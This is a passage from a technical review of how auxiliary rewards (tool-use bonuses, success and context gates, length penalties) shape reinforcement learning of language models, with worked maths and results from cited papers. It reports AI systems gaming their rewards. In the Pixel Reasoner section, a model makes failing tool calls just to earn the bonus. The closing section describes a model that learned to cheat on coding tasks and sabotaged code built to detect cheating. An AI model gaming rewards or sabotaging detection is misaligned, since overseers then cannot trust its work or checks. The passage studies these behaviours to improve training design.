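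However, it helps even less during a cold start than an ordinary gated bonus does. If searching raises success from 1% to 2%, it adds only a hundredth as much to the advantage of searching as the ordinary bonus would.

Estimating the success rates for each question also takes many attempts. *AdaTooler-V* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model to answer each question eight times with tools and eight times without. For a training set of about 300,000 questions, that is about 4.8 million runs before reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model begins.

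Even sixteen runs give a poor estimate for any one question. If the success rate is around 50%, the standard error of the difference between success rates with and without tools is about 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 200 runs of each kind. The errors partly cancel over a large training set, but many questions will get a bonus of the wrong size or even the wrong sign. The larger model may also need tools on different questions from the smaller one.

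In AdaTooler-V, the measured difference $\Delta S$ replaces the success gate. With $n$ tool calls out of an allowed maximum of $n_{\max}$, the bonus is

$$0.6\,\Delta S\,\exp\left(-2\left(\frac{n - n_{\max}}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right)$$

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If tools raise success by 50 points, a wrong answer earns a bonus of 0.3 with the maximum number of calls and about 0.04 with none. The formula therefore rewards further calls even after the first has returned the information the model needs. On questions where tools lower success, the formula penalises calls.

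The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9% on four tests, compared with 67.6% for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues also report that its responses became shorter early in training, which they attribute to fewer unnecessary tool calls. They didn't compare their reward with a success-gated bonus, so the gain doesn't show that measuring the contribution works better than gating.

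Comparing the attempts that training already produces takes less computation. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, do this for optional tools, which might help but aren't essential to the task. They sample eight attempts at a question and separate those that used an optional tool from those that didn't. If the attempts with the tool succeeded more often, and the others succeeded no more than once, the difference in success rates becomes a bonus for the successful attempts that used the tool. This appears to need no extra attempts, and the comparison always reflects the current model.

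But the measured gate can reward a useless tool by chance. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success with or without an optional tool, and four of the eight attempts in a group use it, those four will do better than the others and earn a bonus in about 32% of groups. The bonus can't be negative, so groups where the attempts with the tool do worse don't offset these. Guo and colleagues also give a separate bonus to every correct answer that used an optional tool, which adds the ordinary success gate back alongside the measured one.

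The experiments tested the rewards for choosing tools only as a package. Removing the package lowered the score on a test requiring several tools from 60.1 to 50.7. Most of the package consisted of rewards for tools that the training data marked as necessary, so this drop is weak evidence about the effect of the measured bonus.

Comparing attempts with and without the tool can also mislead when the model chose whether to use it, because the model may call the tool mainly when its reasoning is going well or mainly when it is stuck. *CoBRA* (2026) avoids this by making the choice for the model. In half of its design, the training code suppresses a tool call at the first decision, and in the other half it starts the attempt with one. The difference in reward then enters the advantage. This also ensures that both kinds of attempt are present even if the model would otherwise call the tool every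 time, so the algorithm can still detect that a call is unnecessary.

A measurement of how much tools help can go out of date as the model learns. *ToolVision* (2026) estimates this benefit before reinforcement learning and sets the bonus to zero on ordinary questions. If the model later learns to answer some of the remaining questions without tools, the bonus will still reward calls it no longer needs. *ToolVision* also estimates the benefit for each question rather than each call, so a pointless call can earn the bonus on a question where a good call would have helped.

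Zhao and colleagues repeat the comparison with the current model, but use it to choose training questions rather than to set a bonus. They keep a question only if giving the model the correct crop raises its accuracy by a set amount. They also reward correct answers without a zoom when the model can reliably answer that way. The resulting model was 94.5% accurate at judging whether the substituted crops contained the object, and its accuracy on V\* rose from 78.5% to 90.1%. The method requires the correct crop for each question, so Zhao and colleagues had to build a system that finds small objects, writes questions about them and checks the answers.

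### A test that would isolate the gate

None of these experiments separates the effect of the gate from the effect of having a bonus at all. Kim et al. and Ma et al. each compared a gated bonus with no bonus, but didn't train a matching model with an ungated bonus. Dong et al. came closer by training models with a gated bonus, an ungated bonus and no bonus, but their gated and ungated bonuses measured different things.

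For a direct test, researchers would train three copies of the same model: one with no bonus, one with a gated bonus, and one with an ungated bonus of the same size for the same behaviour. They would train each version several times and compare versions that are equally accurate on ordinary questions, since a more capable model might zoom less simply because it needs to zoom less often.

The test questions should include some where zooming helps, some where it is useless because the object already fills the picture, and some where it does harm because the crop cuts out necessary context. Some prompts could also ask the model not to zoom. The main measure would be how often each model zooms when doing so is useless, harmful or against the prompt's instructions. If the gated model zooms more than the model with no bonus, the bonus has left a habit despite the gate. If it zooms less than the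 ungated model, the gate has at least reduced the habit. Substituting crops, as Zhao and colleagues did, would show whether the models still use the content of the crops.

The gate should help least where the training questions are easy, so the experiment should include both an easy and a hard training set. Continuing to train each model without its bonus would show how quickly the zooming fades. If a model already zooms on every attempt, the zooming may not fade at all unless the researchers block it on some attempts.

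## Paying an auxiliary reward only in specified situations

A success gate rewards needless zooming on easy questions because it depends only on whether the answer is right. A designer who knows in advance which questions need zooming can instead use a context gate, which gives the bonus only on those questions.

### How a context gate differs from a success gate

Let $C$ be 1 when the situation qualifies for the bonus and 0 when it doesn't. With a bonus of $\lambda$, the expected reward is

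$$J_{\text{context}} = P(\text{success}) + \lambda\, P(\text{behaviour and } C = 1)$$

When $C$ depends on the prompt or the stage of training, its value is known before the attempt starts. The designer can therefore give the bonus for failed attempts too, so the agent can start learning before it succeeds at the task.

The drawback is that, within the chosen situations, the model gets the bonus whether or not it succeeds at the task. If the question-answering model gets 0.3 for searching on questions about recent events, it can still gain reward by searching and then giving up on the ones it rarely gets right.

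The gate does limit the damage to average success. With an ungated bonus, the best policy can fall short of the highest attainable success rate $p^*$ by up to $\lambda$. A context gate scales that limit by the share of situations that qualify:

$$p \geq p^* - \lambda\, P(C = 1)$$

If a tenth of the prompts qualify for a bonus of 0.3, the best policy loses at most 3 percentage points of average success. However, all of that loss can fall on the qualifying prompts, lowering their success rate by up to 30 points. The bound also doesn't apply if training produces a policy other than the best one, as happened with Wang's household-task agent.

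Gates that depend on the state have another weakness, because the agent can often choose which states it reaches. If a model earns a bonus for searching whenever it has written that it is unsure, it can learn to write that just to get the bonus. Gates that depend on the prompt or the stage of training avoid this problem because the model can't change either one.

### A length penalty that grows as questions get easier

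Designers often combine the two kinds of gate. Tan and colleagues adjust a length penalty to the difficulty of the question, which they measure by how many of the model's eight attempts are correct. If $\delta$ attempts are correct, each correct one gets

$$R_{\text{length}} = -0.2\,\bigl(1 - e^{-0.2\,\delta}\bigr)\, z$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average for correct attempts. Wrong attempts get no length reward.

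The multiplier changes gradually, so a question with four correct attempts gets 69% of the penalty for a question with eight. But the training algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shifts the penalty's effect much further toward easy questions. The table shows how much advantage a correct answer loses for each standard deviation of extra length, before the method's later corrections and assuming no attempt reaches the token limit. The last column replaces the varying multiplier with a constant 0.16.

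| Correct attempts out of eight | Penalty per standard deviation | Loss of advantage | Loss with a constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.151 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When all eight attempts are correct, the multiplier cancels out. It mainly protects hard questions, where it more than halves the pressure to be brief. Even a constant penalty would put most of the pressure on the easiest questions.

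Tan and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter model without the length penalty, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

| Test | Average tokens | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6,962 → 6,580 | −5% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7,638 → 7,092 | −7% | 38.8% → 39.2% |
| AMC | 3,721 → 3,215 | −14% | 88.4% → 90.5% |
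| MATH | 2,953 → 2,318 | −22% | 94.8% → 94.4% |

The penalty shortened answers most on the easiest test and least on the two hardest, with little change in accuracy on three of the four. A difficulty-dependent penalty should produce this pattern. However, a constant penalty should also shorten easy answers most, and the experiment didn't test one. It only removed the whole penalty.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) takes a similar approach, with a target length that changes during training and a heavier penalty for long answers to easy questions. It reports better accuracy and shorter answers for models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Penalizing length more heavily on easy questions still carries some risk. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), training on data that was too simple made the reasoning length collapse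 rapidly, and shortening too quickly hurt accuracy.

### A penalty that switches off when accuracy drops

A context gate can also respond to how training is going. The developers of Kimi k1.5 added a length penalty only late in training because it interfered with early learning. In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) first tried applying the same penalty from the start while training a model on logic puzzles, using four weights between 0.01 and 1. Responses quickly became very short, and performance suffered.

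Their own method, Short-RL, gives the length reward only to correct responses, and only while the accuracy of the current training batch is close to the best so far:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if the response is correct and } \text{acc} \geq \text{acc}_{\max} - \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here acc is the batch accuracy, $\text{acc}_{\max}$ is the highest batch accuracy so far and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The value of $\beta$ is 0.5 for any response close enough in length to the shortest correct one (within 200 tokens in one experiment). For longer responses, $\beta$ depends on length, reaching −0.5 for the longest correct response.

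The accuracy condition suspends the length reward after a drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues describe it as delaying the reward until training has stabilised, but under the formula the reward is on from the first batch, when the current accuracy is also the best so far, and it stays on if accuracy remains low and steady. The success gate provides most of the protection during a cold start, since a model with no correct responses can't receive a length reward.

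The comparison with the best batch also becomes stricter as training goes on, because a lucky batch permanently raises the threshold. Suppose true accuracy stays at 60% and batch accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. After a hundred batches, the best will typically be about 67.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the length reward then applies only to batches that reach 62.5%, or about one in five. Comparing averages over several batches would avoid most of this drift.

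On the logic puzzles, Short-RL reduced response length by 40% and improved performance by 14%. On maths problems, it reduced length by 33% and roughly maintained performance. Both reductions are averages over training steps, so they measure how much less text the model generated during training, not how much shorter the finished model's answers are. Making training more efficient is an explicit aim of a later version of the paper, *Shorten After You’re Right*.

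The accuracy condition seems to improve on the success gate alone. Without it, the other two parts of the method preserved the variety of the model's responses, but performance was unstable in at least one setting. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes needs longer reasoning to acquire a new skill, and that a length penalty at that point hinders learning. This explanation is plausible but untested. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) calls it an open question why length penalties applied only to correct answers resist collapse, and when they too become unstable.

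### A bonus that stops at a target rate

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to keep practising with tools that enlarge part of an image or select frames from a video. Before any special training, the model was right 23.2% of the time when it used one of these tools and 49.5% of the time when it reasoned in text alone. Training on correct answers would therefore discourage the model from using the tools before it had learned how.

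Su and colleagues pay a bonus for using a tool only while tool use on that question is below a target of 30%. If $f$ is the share of the eight responses that used a tool, each of those responses earns

$$b = 0.5\,\max(0.3 - f,\; 0)$$

If only one response uses a tool, it gets a bonus of 0.0875. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, none gets a bonus. The bonus doesn't require a correct answer. A response also loses 0.05 for every tool call after its first.

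This rule also has a cold-start problem, because it gives no reward until the model tries the behaviour. If the model uses a tool on 1% of attempts, 92% of groups contain no attempt that could earn the bonus. Su and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate 7,500 worked examples, most of which used the tools. Some examples included a deliberate mistake, such as enlarging the wrong region, followed by a correction.

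After this warm-up, the model used tools on about 55% of its attempts. Without the bonus, tool use fell to zero within 240 steps of reinforcement learning. With the bonus, it fell for about 50 steps, levelled off for 150 and then rose to about 80%. Accuracy improved modestly on all four tests.

| Training | V\* | TallyQA (counting) | MVBench (video) | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
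| Warm-up, then no bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| Bonus, but no warm-up | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Warm-up, then bonus | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The model without the warm-up started at about 20% tool use and ended at zero. The size of the bonus helps explain this. Using a tool initially lowered the model's accuracy by about 26 points, and a bonus of at most 0.0875 couldn't make up for that.

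The final rate of 80% is well above the target, even though the bonus disappears once three of the eight responses use a tool. Su and colleagues attribute the high rate to the many training questions that required close inspection. If they are right, the bonus kept the model using tools until the task reward could sustain that behavior.

The same formula did less well on the spatial questions that Kim and colleagues used, where it drove tool use to nearly 100% with only a marginal gain in accuracy. This may be partly because a group of eight responses gives a noisy estimate of the tool-use rate. When the true rate is 40%, about 30% of groups still contain just one or two responses with a tool and so receive the bonus. Noise can't fully explain the rise, though, because at a true rate of 60% only 5% of groups receive the bonus. In any case, the formula encourages more tool use below the 30%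 target but doesn't penalize exceeding it, so a designer who also wants an upper limit has to add one.

One of Su and colleagues' own runs casts doubt on their argument that the shrinking bonus prevents reward hacking. When they left the examples with corrected mistakes out of the warm-up, the model learned to make tool calls that failed, ignore the error messages and answer by reasoning in text. It could earn both the bonus for the call and the task reward for the answer. A success gate wouldn't have prevented this either, since many of the answers were right.

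### What keeps a behaviour inside its context

Batch accuracy and the rate of tool use in a group are training statistics that don't appear in the model's input. Gates based on them can affect how a behaviour develops, but they can't train the model to produce it in one situation and not in another. That requires a context that can be inferred from the input, such as a question's topic or, less reliably, its difficulty.

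Suppose half the training prompts are questions about recent events and half are sums. Searching raises accuracy on recent events from 50% to 55%, but lowers it on sums from 95% to 80% because the results distract the model. The model gets a bonus of 0.3 only for searching on recent events. The last column adds a penalty of 0.25 for searching on sums.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average reward with bonus | With bonus and penalty |
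|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 72.5% | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Always search | 67.5% | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Search on recent events only | 75.0% | 0.900 | 0.900 |

A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart does best by searching only when asked about recent events, with or without the penalty. If it can learn only one habit for both, the bonus makes it search on every prompt, and its accuracy on sums falls by 15 points even though it never earned a bonus on them. The penalty reverses this but also stops the model from searching when asked about recent events. A penalty outside the context therefore can't replace a context that the model can recognise.

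Even a model that can tell the prompts apart may not do so at first. The same parameters produce its answers to both, so reinforcing searches on recent events can also make it search more on sums. Training can correct this only if it includes sums. In this example the task reward is enough to correct it, because searching makes the model get sums wrong more often. If the model got every sum right with or without a search, a search with no auxiliary reward would receive the same total reward as no search, and the model could keep searching on sums.

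Even a tiny penalty would then make a difference, because group-relative training gives it full weight when every attempt is correct. But the penalty works only if some attempts don't search, so the designer should apply it before the model searches on every attempt.

Length rewards give some evidence of what happens when training covers only one context. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths data alone to give shorter answers. Its two main methods cut length by 36% and 50% on a maths test, and by 30% and 45% on a test of common-sense questions, without reducing accuracy on either. Answers also became shorter on science, coding and long-document tasks. On the coding and long-document tests, two simpler kinds of training, including reinforcement learning without a length penalty, outperformed the other methods for shortening answers.

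Most of the brevity thus carried over to common-sense questions, although the model had received no reward for brevity there. The length penalty may not be the only cause, because both methods also included a stage in which the model imitated selected answers. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) adds that a tight token limit during training may make a model prefer shorter outputs regardless of the length reward.

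When the prompt states the context, the model can learn to condition its behaviour on it. In *L1* (2025), each prompt states a length constraint, and the reward depends on how well the response meets it. The trained model also followed such constraints on types of task it wasn't trained on. It learned to match the length of its answer to the instruction, so a user can ask for a long answer or a short one. A penalty that favours shorter answers on every prompt can't teach this.

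### Changing the prompt without changing the reward

Research on inoculation prompting suggests that the wording of training prompts can affect how far a behaviour spreads even when the reward stays the same. The technique is to request an unwanted behaviour explicitly during training, then omit the request when using the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, using prompts that included an instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. This is likely because the instruction already made Spanish the expected response, so there was less need for training to change the model's default language.

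Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in training but showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

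For a context gate, these results suggest stating in the prompt when the behaviour is wanted, for example by adding "check your answer with a search" to the questions that carry the bonus. The model might then be less likely to search when a prompt doesn't ask for it. But neither experiment varied which attempts earned a reward. The cheating model was rewarded for cheating with either wording, and the Spanish experiment used imitation, without rewards, so they can't show how much a context gate would reduce the spread of a behaviour, or whether an instruction would still help once training also included prompts on which the behaviour earned nothing.
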